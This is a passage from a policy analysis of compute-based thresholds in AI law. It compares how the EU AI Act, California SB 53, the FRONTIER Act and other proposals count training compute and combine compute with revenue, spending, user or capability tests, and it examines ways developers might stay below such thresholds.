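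**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 8 × 10^24 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps the best tenth, it has one trillion tokens and has used four-fifths of the EU threshold before it starts training the new model. Erben and colleagues would have left most synthetic data out, because anyone can reuse it to train another model and an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the Act's preamble, which mentions synthetic data by name.

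**Reinforcement learning after pre-training.** In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts can use most of the computing. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the work. They would count the self-play too. The Commission's general rule seems to require the same, although its annex never mentions reinforcement learning. The Commission does exempt the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.

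This question mattered less when developers used almost all their compute for pre-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training.

**Failed and restarted runs.** The Commission exempts experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something, and Erben and colleagues also leave out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues would count them. Developers sometimes train several versions of a model and release the best, and Casper and colleagues see the rejected versions as part of producing it. The Commission's reasoning about synthetic data supports them. If a developer must count all 100 samples it needed to find the best ten, it should seemingly also count all ten models it needed to find the best one.

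Restarts after a hardware fault make a smaller difference to the count. The developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats some steps, which the hardware method counts twice and the formula counts once. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but these failures lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

**Teacher models.** In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission exempts the compute used to train the teacher. The compute used to generate the teacher's outputs can still count, as private synthetic data, but it is usually much less than the teacher's training compute. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too, and cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6m. That figure excluded R1, the model V3 had learned from. But a teacher may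 have many students, as well as paying customers of its own, and counting its full training against every student would put some very modest models over the threshold.

**Later fine-tuning.** When the original developer keeps improving a model, the Commission adds the extra compute to the same model's total, so a model can cross the threshold after release. Another company that fine-tunes the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it, enough to train a new model above the EU threshold, and normally remain outside the rules for providers. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the one-third mark. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have used a fixed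 figure, treating a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

Developers can also combine several models into one. Erben and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. They suggest counting only the largest model's compute, which gives 10^25. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the combined weights, for a total of 10^26.

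These choices can easily decide whether a law applies. The figures in this example are invented:

| Part of the project | Operations (× 10^24) | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the final model | 8 | counted | counted |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.5 | counted | counted |
| Writing private synthetic data | 1 | counted | counted |
| Failed trial runs | 3 | exempt | counted |
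| Training the teacher model | 20 | exempt | counted |
| **Total** | **33.5** | **10.5** | **33.5** |

The EU threshold is 10 on this scale. The project is just above the threshold under the Commission's rules and at more than three times the threshold under Casper and colleagues' principles. The Forum's approach would probably count only the training of the final model, which gives 9.5, just below the threshold.

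### What the thresholds switch on

| Law | Threshold | What it switches on | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text (the Commission's indicative test) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Duties since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
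| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Signed October 2023, rescinded January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new frontier model and incident reports, plus a safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500m | Duties since 1 January 2026 |
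| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports, mainly from developers with revenue above $500m | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Illinois' SB 315 also uses the 10^26 threshold. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms.

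The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk allows exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can try to show that it is not among the most advanced, but the developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards don't help the developer's case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In California, by contrast, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer can't exempt a model above it by arguing that the model is harmless.

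Under the EU rules, developers must estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep checking the total while it develops the model.

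A compute count made for the EU may not be correct under California's SB 53. SB 53 counts the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but it has no rule on compute used for synthetic data or teacher models. A company near the threshold of 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself whether that compute counts as "training".

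*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds also attach no duties to inference, the computing a model does when people use it. The Commission counts inference toward the total only when it feeds back into training, such as when a model writes training data, and not when the model answers a customer's question.

### Who can check the figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it surveys all rely on developers to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical means of checking whether the figures are accurate or whether developers have disclosed every relevant run. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify it, but only if it discovers the failure.

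Erben and colleagues describe several possible checks. The easiest is to ask the developer for both estimates and compare them. This would catch careless mistakes, but a dishonest developer could make the estimates agree because it supplies the inputs to both.

Cloud companies are a more independent source, and they can see how many chips a customer used and for how long. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand this information from them, and they may resist to protect their customers' confidentiality. The check also fails when a developer runs its own data centre. For example, xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100 chips in July 2024. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. Even a regulator who knew that the cluster was busy all year would not know how xAI had divided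 the work among its models.

Regulators could also compare a model's test results with its declared compute and investigate any model that performs better than that compute would suggest. This might expose a false declaration, but it would also cast suspicion on a developer that had found a more efficient way to train. Whistleblowers could tell regulators which explanation is correct, and Erben and colleagues want protected channels for them. Casper and colleagues propose that developers file an itemised, auditable report with a justification for each estimate and exemption, much as companies do with their financial accounts.

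Independent researchers can check the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of chips. Developers of closed models usually don't publish these figures. No outside group appears to have published an estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models released in 2026, so the public cannot check which of them exceed 10^26 operations, or by how much.

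### How simple is it?

The arithmetic for training compute is even easier than Basel I's, but its inputs are less settled. A bank calculates its leverage ratio from externally audited accounts that follow common standards, whereas a developer decides many of the accounting questions itself and nobody audits the result.

The counting method matters little for a model far above the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is over 10^25 on either method, even with the least favourable guess about utilisation. For models within a factor of about three of the threshold, how a teacher model or private synthetic data is counted can determine which side they fall on. In the EU, where the threshold is 10^25, the developers with the largest budgets have mostly moved above that range, so the hard counting questions fall mainly on smaller companies, which have fewer people to answer them. A threshold of 10^26 is closer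 to the frontier, so large developers have the same reason to care about what counts.

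## Choosing what triggers the rules: compute, spending, revenue, users or test scores

Lawmakers who find compute too hard to measure can instead use a developer's spending or revenue, the number of people who use its model, or the model's test scores. Each has supporters, and most recent American proposals combine compute with at least one financial measure.

### What a trigger has to do

A trigger for rules about catastrophic risk should track that risk well enough to separate the developers worth watching from the rest. It has to be measurable before the harm happens, and it should be hard to manipulate and easy for an outsider to check. Developers should also be able to tell early whether the law will cover them, because a developer that finds out only after release can't go back and change how it managed its training data.

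*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists similar criteria, including whether outsiders can verify the figure. It cites an earlier New York rule on AI hiring software, which let companies decide whether it applied to them. Few published anything, and outsiders couldn't tell which of the rest were breaking the law.

The scores below are rough judgements, and they assume that the law is aimed at catastrophes.

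| Trigger | Tracks risk | Measurable before harm | Hard to manipulate | Cheap to check | Certainty for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | fair | good | fair | fair | good |
| Training cost | fair | good | fair | fair | fair |
| Company revenue | poor | fair | good | good | good |
| AI research spending | fair | good | fair | fair | good |
| Number of users | poor | poor | fair | fair | fair |
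| Capability scores | good | poor | poor | poor | poor |

Training cost depends on the price of chips as well as the amount of compute. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100m to train, at average cloud prices. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, thought that any run of that size would cost more than $100m at the time, so the cost test would make no difference at first. Heim and Koessler estimated in the same year that 10^26 operations would cost about $70m. At that price, a developer could have used up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test also stops covering training runs that are no less dangerous than before.

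Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, because large companies already have audited accounts. But it has little to do with danger, and a new company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. The California Report advises against general measures of company size for this reason. DeepSeek was a small company when its models became influential, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can look small by number of employees. A size test may also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

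The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with use, such as a faulty model that thousands of employers rely on to screen applicants. The EU's AI Act lists it among the factors the Commission may consider, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users. But a model that can help build a biological weapon could cause a disaster with only one user. Nobody can count users until after release, and a developer that lets people download its model may never know how many people use it.

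The California Report mainly advises lawmakers to choose a trigger that fits the rule's purpose. To spare startups, they can exempt companies by revenue or staff size. Rules on the misuse of dangerous abilities should depend on test results, and rules on disruption from widespread use should depend on the number of users. A single law may therefore need different triggers for different duties. The report also recommends letting regulators replace a measure that has stopped working, since adjusting its threshold may not be enough.

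### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for an entity-based trigger, which applies to a company rather than a single model. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1bn in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on advanced AI research and development aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure as an illustration, and suggest that a law could count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

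Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A bank's product can become risky overnight because something has gone wrong elsewhere in the bank, so American law often regulates the institution. Similarly, an AI developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from theft by a foreign government. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Or it might combine dozens of small models, none of which used much compute, into a system as dangerous as one large model.

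These examples support duties that cover the whole company, but they don't show that the trigger must be a fact about the company. A law could apply to any developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations and then regulate everything it does, including how it vets its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would have many of the same benefits and might be a sensible intermediate step.

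Their case for the trigger itself rests more on how hard it is to define a model. Developers combine models, fine-tune them and connect them to other software, so it is often unclear when a changed model has become a new one. Some models may soon learn continuously while people use them, which blurs the line between training and use. AI-run research makes the problem worse. A covered model might discover a better design, which the developer then uses to train a successor that stays below the compute threshold. A model-based law needs a rule for whether the successor inherits its predecessor's status, including when human researchers did half the work. An entity-based law covers the developer either way, and the developer can report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, however it divides its work into models.

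Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do and is easier for legislators without technical training to follow. A high spending threshold would exempt startups and let a small agency concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms.

Spending also raises accounting problems. A company whose engineers work on both a general model and a narrow product has to divide their salaries between the two, and it may use the same chips for research and for serving customers. As with counting compute, these problems matter mainly near the threshold, so they matter less for a company that spends $5bn than for one that spends $900m.

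A bigger problem is that the trigger can miss developers who spend little. A small firm might train a specialised model on biological data for a few million dollars, or find a cheap way to match last year's best models, and let anyone download the result. DeepSeek, which reported such low costs for V3, had raised $7.4bn by June 2026, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026), so a $1bn spending test could well cover it in future. But that would be more than a year after it released the models that made it famous, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

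The size threshold for American banks missed Silicon Valley Bank in much the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those models. They would still want it for the leading companies, where new dangers are likely to appear first, and would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This is a fair defence of entity-based regulation as one part of a system, but someone mainly worried about a cheap, downloadable model that helps terrorists will want another trigger as well.

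### Defining the frontier by ability

A law could cover models according to what they can do instead of using proxies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of capability tests. They chose this definition to make clear that they care about ability rather than inputs, but they concede that proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

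If the best model scores 80 on such a test today and the best model a year ago scored 60, every model that scores at least 60 counts as frontier. If progress had been slower and last year's best had scored 78, a model that scores 70 would not count, although it would be just as capable as one that scores 70 in the first case. Brundage and colleagues point out that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope. A slowdown could also bring more systems into scope if slower companies use the time to catch up. The definition also misses specialised models that do poorly on general tests but have one dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a rule could add separate thresholds for particular risks and cover any model that meets one of them.

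A definition relative to the frontier also has a weakness when a model's danger doesn't depend on how it compares with other models. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon this year will still be able to next year, when better models may have pushed it out of the definition and more people may have access to it.

The EU also defines its category by ability, although its compute threshold is better known. The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to meet this test. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure after considering its test results, training data, users and other factors, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models.

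*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes starting with a compute threshold that the regulator reviews on a fixed cycle. The regulator would later move to a "workable capabilities-based definition" with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals from the developer of Claude, also says a capability threshold may make sense later, but neither document drafts one.

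The White House may have got further towards a trigger based on test scores. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", according to the Cravath newsletter. *AI News Today July 3 2026* (2026), a post on the company blog of Build Fast with AI, cites the Financial Times as reporting that officials and developers were negotiating classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify. Secret tests are harder to game because developers can't train a model on the questions, but developers also can't work out in advance whether their models will qualify. That uncertainty may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but it would be hard to defend in a law that imposes fines.

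Bullock and colleagues discuss the more unusual idea of defining the frontier by what regulators don't yet understand. American chemicals law already does something like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have manufactured in the country, and any chemical that isn't on it counts as new. An AI model would likewise leave the frontier category once regulators were familiar with it. Deciding when they were familiar enough could be as difficult as measuring the risk.

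### Why a test score makes a difficult trigger

A capability score is more directly related to the danger than compute is, and it remains meaningful when developers find more efficient ways to train. But it has three disadvantages as a trigger.

Developers can test a model's abilities properly only after training it. A law triggered by test scores therefore can't impose duties during training, such as protecting a half-finished model from theft.

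A model's score also depends on how it is tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, and that its abilities depend partly on the software around it. A legal definition would have to specify the questions, the thinking time, the tools and the number of attempts. Each choice could change which models the law covers, and a developer could challenge any of them in court. People also disagree about what to include when measuring compute, but those disputes are about how to add up a single quantity.

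The worst problem is that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer does better not to look. Suppose two developers have identical models. One tests whether its model can help with cyberattacks, finds that it can, and comes under the law. The other doesn't test and stays outside the law, which has therefore penalised the more careful company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives perverse, particularly because the public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. They would consider a trigger for models that clearly show very dangerous abilities, but would draft it cautiously.

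This incentive is much weaker if a government body runs the tests, or if another trigger already brings the developer under the law and the developer has to test anyway. Scores are therefore better suited to deciding what a covered developer must do than to deciding which developers the law covers. As a trigger, they work best as the EU uses them, where the regulator can add a model that the routine test missed.

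A US agency that wanted to switch from compute to test scores would also need clear permission from Congress. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Bullock and colleagues warn that permission to update a compute threshold might not let an agency consider anything else.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

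Suppose six of 20 developers pass a compute test, five pass a revenue test, and four pass both. A law that joins the tests with "and" applies only to developers that pass both, so it covers four. A law that joins them with "or" applies to developers that pass at least one, so it covers 6 + 5 − 4 = 7. Adding a test with "and" can only reduce the number of developers covered, while adding one with "or" can only increase it.

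According to Bullock and colleagues, the version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much. It would have covered more models as training became more efficient. That summer, after protests that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and required models to both exceed the compute threshold and cost more than $100m to train. The final version would have stopped covering large models as computing became cheaper. It would also have let an agency change the compute threshold but not the $100m.

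California's SB 53, which did become law, and three federal proposals show how much the wording matters. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since turned its framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress.

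| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | over 10^26 | none for basic duties; for a safety framework, **and** revenue over $500m a year |
| ARI blueprint | at least 10^26 | **and** at least $100m spent on training in the past year |
| Anthropic framework | over 10^25 | **and** either AI revenue over $500m a year **or** AI research spending over $1bn a year |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | over 10^26 | none |
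| FRONTIER Act, "large" | over 10^26 | **and** revenue over $50m **and** at least $1bn of AI development spending, both over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | over 10^26 | **and** revenue over $5bn **and** at least $10bn of AI development spending, both over 36 months |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. A very large developer must also have a licensed outside organisation assess whether its precautions are adequate. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

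Three hypothetical developers show how the clauses differ. Alder is a small company that spends little on training and lets anyone download its model. Birch is a well-funded newcomer that has just started selling. Cedar is an established software company with very efficient training methods.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
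| Training spend, past year | $90m | $600m | $150m |
| Revenue, past year | $20m | $15m | $30bn ($2bn from AI) |
| AI research spending, past year | $250m | $1.5bn | $3bn |
| Revenue, 36 months | $30m | $15m | $85bn |
| AI development spending, 36 months | $400m | $2.5bn | $8bn |
| **SB 53** | basic duties | basic duties | outside |
| **ARI blueprint** | outside | covered | outside |
| **Anthropic framework** | outside | covered | covered |
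| **FRONTIER Act** | lowest tier | lowest tier | outside |

Cedar is by far the richest of the three, but only Anthropic's framework covers it. The others require a training run of 10^26 operations, whatever the company's revenue or spending. Cedar meets Anthropic's lower threshold of 10^25, and that framework's financial conditions exclude most of the small companies that would worry about the cost of complying at that level.

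Birch has spent $2.5bn on AI in 36 months but is still in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act because it has earned only $15m. The bill counts a developer as large only if it passes both a spending test and a revenue test. Birch already passes the spending test, so it will become large once its revenue over 36 months exceeds $50m, an average of less than $17m a year. SB 53 won't require a safety framework from Birch until it earns more than $500m in one year. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors used the same figure in their June discussion draft, which defined a large developer by revenue of more than $500m in the previous year, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act Proposing Federal Preemption* (2026). The new version reaches companies that spend heavily before they earn much, though a laboratory with no revenue could spend any amount and stay in the lowest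 tier.

Anthropic's "or" avoids this gap because Birch's research spending is enough without any revenue. It also makes some accounting disputes irrelevant. If Cedar adds an AI assistant to its office software, nobody can say exactly how much of the subscription price is AI revenue, but Cedar is covered anyway because it spends $3bn on research. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, an earlier Anthropic proposal used a similar "or", covering companies with about $100m in revenue or about $1bn in research or capital spending. The 2026 framework raises the revenue figure fivefold and adds the compute test.

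Alder used more than 10^26 operations, but ARI's blueprint doesn't cover it because it spent $90m on training, less than the $100m threshold. If ARI joined its tests with "or" instead of "and", they would cover all three developers. If Alder's model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would at least impose their lightest duties. If Alder had got the same result with 8 × 10^25 operations, none of the four would cover it. The EU's threshold still would if Alder offered the model there.

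Broader triggers subject more harmless developers to the rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions. If the government can hire such regulators, a legislature could more freely join tests with "or", so that meeting any one of them is enough.

The proposals also differ in who could change the scope later. ARI would have the regulator adjust the compute threshold as it becomes a worse proxy, and Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. An earlier federal bill with a single compute test would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could put it into effect, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.

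The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years, but the official in charge may only raise the thresholds. The official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold because they make smaller training runs more capable. If Cedar's next model proved dangerous at 6 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover Cedar.

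## How developers can stay below a threshold or move risk elsewhere

An efficient developer like Cedar stays below 10^26 operations without trying to. Other developers might stay below it deliberately, either by training an equally capable model with less compute, which lowers the count without reducing the risk, or by shifting risk to something the count leaves out, such as the computing a model does when people use it. A bank under a leverage limit does something similar when it swaps safe bonds for risky loans.

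AI developers usually gain less from avoiding a limit than banks do. A bank at its leverage limit gains from every such swap. Crossing a compute threshold only triggers duties, so a developer gains only if it stays below the threshold, and then it saves only the cost of those duties. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations has no legal reason to trim it to 4 × 10^26 if both are above the threshold. The incentive is strongest for companies whose planned runs are slightly above the threshold, or that have a cheap way to get well below it.

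*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The paper predates the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which closed some of the gaps it describes.

### Building on an existing model

The simplest way to stay below a threshold was to train a model to just under it, then continue training and call that fine-tuning. The revoked US executive order left it unclear whether the second stage counted toward the threshold. The EU and California now count both stages.

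Model expansion is harder to deal with. A developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger one and then trains the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. A developer that stopped just short of 10^25 operations could therefore have a model as good as one trained from scratch with between 1.25 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^25. But the experiments behind this range mostly used small models. The 76% is for an image-recognition model, and the same method saved only 39% on BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018. The savings may be smaller for large developers, who would also have to build on the small model's design.

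The European Commission counts the compute used to train the small model as well as the compute used to expand it, and SB 53 appears to do the same, but neither adjusts for the compute saved by not training the larger model from scratch. If training the small model took 2 × 10^24 operations and expanding it took 7 × 10^24, the total would be 9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold of 10^25. If this method saved 50% of the compute, the resulting model would be as capable as one trained from scratch with 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

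Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, may save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a saving of up to a factor of ten, but much of their evidence compares the student's size with the teacher's, which proves little unless the two perform equally well. Their most direct comparison, between distilled and ordinary models with the same performance, shows a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5.

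Distillation is also more useful to a follower than to the company at the frontier, because it saves more compute in matching an existing model than in surpassing it. In related work on agents that learn by trial and error, researchers who reused an earlier agent needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match it, but only two to five times less to surpass it.

A developer could train its own teacher model above the threshold, keep it private and release only the student. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a version in which the teacher never enters the EU market. The company saves no compute overall, since it has to train both models. But it may want the student anyway because small models are cheaper to run, in which case the legal advantage comes at no extra cost.

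It is unclear how well this would work in the EU. The Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. Yet Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm blog post, interprets them as attributing the original model's compute to its distilled versions when deciding whether those are general-purpose models. The guidelines give this reading some support, because another passage treats everything a developer does with a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model, and names distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary. If the student is legally the same model as its teacher, it may inherit the teacher's status regardless of its own compute total.

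The Commission also considers a model to be on the EU market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it sells. An unreleased teacher model might qualify. In California, keeping the teacher unreleased would not exempt the company from SB 53, which covers companies that have trained a frontier model, whether or not they release it.

### Spending the compute when people use the model

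A developer can also train a smaller model and have it use more compute on each request, by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Most abilities stop improving after that, but in mathematics and coding, using even more compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. The coding exception matters because much of the concern about frontier models is about cyberattacks.

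So a model trained with 10^24 operations might do as well on some tasks as one trained with 10^26. *Beyond Training* makes the same comparison and finds that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's code of practice do not address the compute used to run a model. SB 53, which the paper does not survey, does not address it either.

This route requires more computation every time someone uses the model. The smaller model in this example needs roughly 10^11 operations to write a token, or 10^14 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Using a thousand times as much computation per answer raises that to 10^17, while the larger model would need about 10^15. After about a billion answers, the extra computation will equal the nearly 10^26 operations the developer saved in training.

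A popular chatbot can give a billion answers fairly quickly, so its developer would be unlikely to choose this route just to avoid a threshold. A criminal group that wants one piece of working malicious software needs far fewer. The cost therefore discourages mass-market products much more than the rare, high-stakes uses that worry legislators most.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra compute a model uses when it runs into the training compute that would have brought the same improvement, and add it to the total. Under that rule, the smaller model would count as a 10^26 model. But the customer often decides how long a model reasons, and anyone who downloads a model can run it for as long as they like, so a developer couldn't work out before training whether the law would apply. If the law assumed the heaviest possible use, it might cover hundreds of models, and Pistillo and Villalobos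 acknowledge that regulators would struggle to monitor so many.

*Beyond Training* looks instead at governing use directly. It rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference, and concludes that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. For instance, AI platforms could check their customers' identities and keep records, as some researchers want cloud companies to do for customers who rent chips for training. This is harder for use than for training, because a training run is one long job for an identifiable customer, while use consists of vast numbers of small, often automated requests. Monitoring those requests also intrudes on people's privacy.

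The encouraging ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 measures is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model. These measures could supplement a training threshold for commercial services, but they can't do much about a downloadable model that a developer has kept below the threshold.

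### Combining models and dividing the work

A developer can combine several models by giving each one the others' draft answers to a question. Harned describes an experiment in which six freely available models, combined this way, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of chat answers. Running several models for each answer was still cheaper in this case than using GPT-4o.

The experiment shows that a combination of models can be better than its parts, which no law's compute count reflects. The Commission adds up the compute of models whose weights a developer merges, but models that only exchange text keep their weights separate. The experiment doesn't show that small models can match one above the threshold. Harned points out that each of the six took less than 10^26 operations to train, and GPT-4o probably did too, since Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above that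 figure at the end of 2024. Good chat answers are also weak evidence of dangerous abilities.

CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that this problem will grow because many companies now combine several models and services in one product, while the AI Act assumes a simple chain from model to system to the company that deploys it. California's vetoed SB 1047 did more to address such combinations. Its definition of "post-training modification" included giving a model tools or combining it with other software, according to a California Assembly analysis. But the definition applied only to models that the bill already covered, so a group of small models would have stayed outside the bill.

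When a product combines several models, test results are a better guide than total compute, because a tester can examine the whole product. Adding up the models' compute would be a poor solution, because a travel company whose booking assistant uses three large models from different suppliers could end up with a higher total than any of the suppliers.

Companies can also divide the training of a single model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company continues with another 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. But the second company used less than a third as much compute as the first, so it normally doesn't become a provider. The first isn't responsible for what the second did, so neither has to notify the Commission.

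A single handover can't raise the total much above 1.3 × 10^25 this way, and the companies have to trust each other with the weights. The gap may be theoretical so far, since Out-Law News reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office knew of no existing modification that would bring the modifying company under the systemic-risk rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high one-third threshold on the grounds that it leaves most developers free to adapt models. SB 53 has no such allowance, and its wording seems to let the state add the two companies' compute together.

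The rules are tougher on companies that are separate in name only. Under the European Commission's guidelines, work that one company does on behalf of another counts as the second company's work, and control of the weights may help show who is really modifying a model. When a consortium has a model developed, its coordinator is usually the provider. In California, according to PolicyRisk, the $500m revenue test covers a developer together with its affiliates, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving sales to a subsidiary.

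A developer could also spread one training run across several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. This doesn't lower the legal count, so a developer that fails to report the run is still breaking the law, but the violation is harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That figure comes from a setting where nobody was trying to fool the software, and accuracy falls when developers spread training across providers.

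### Are developers doing this because of the rules?

Most of these changes had good commercial reasons. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that researchers already have strong incentives to find methods that need less training compute. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, almost a year before the EU's duties began, and it would have gained little legally from the change. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 had already taken 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU threshold, by one estimate the paper quotes. Developers moved towards models that reason during use because the approach worked. Whatever the motive, the duties don't apply to a capable model below the threshold.

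A developer that wanted to avoid the rules could simply train a little less. With the scaling relationship that Pistillo and Villalobos use, cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 9.9 × 10^24 raises the model's loss by about 3%. They regard a 2% change as roughly the smallest that researchers can detect reliably, so the developer would give up very little. Getting below 10^25 from a planned 10^26 would raise the loss by about 41%, which few companies would accept just to avoid the rules. This penalty discourages large cuts in training, but it is a much weaker deterrent for developers that can recover the lost ability through distillation or longer reasoning.

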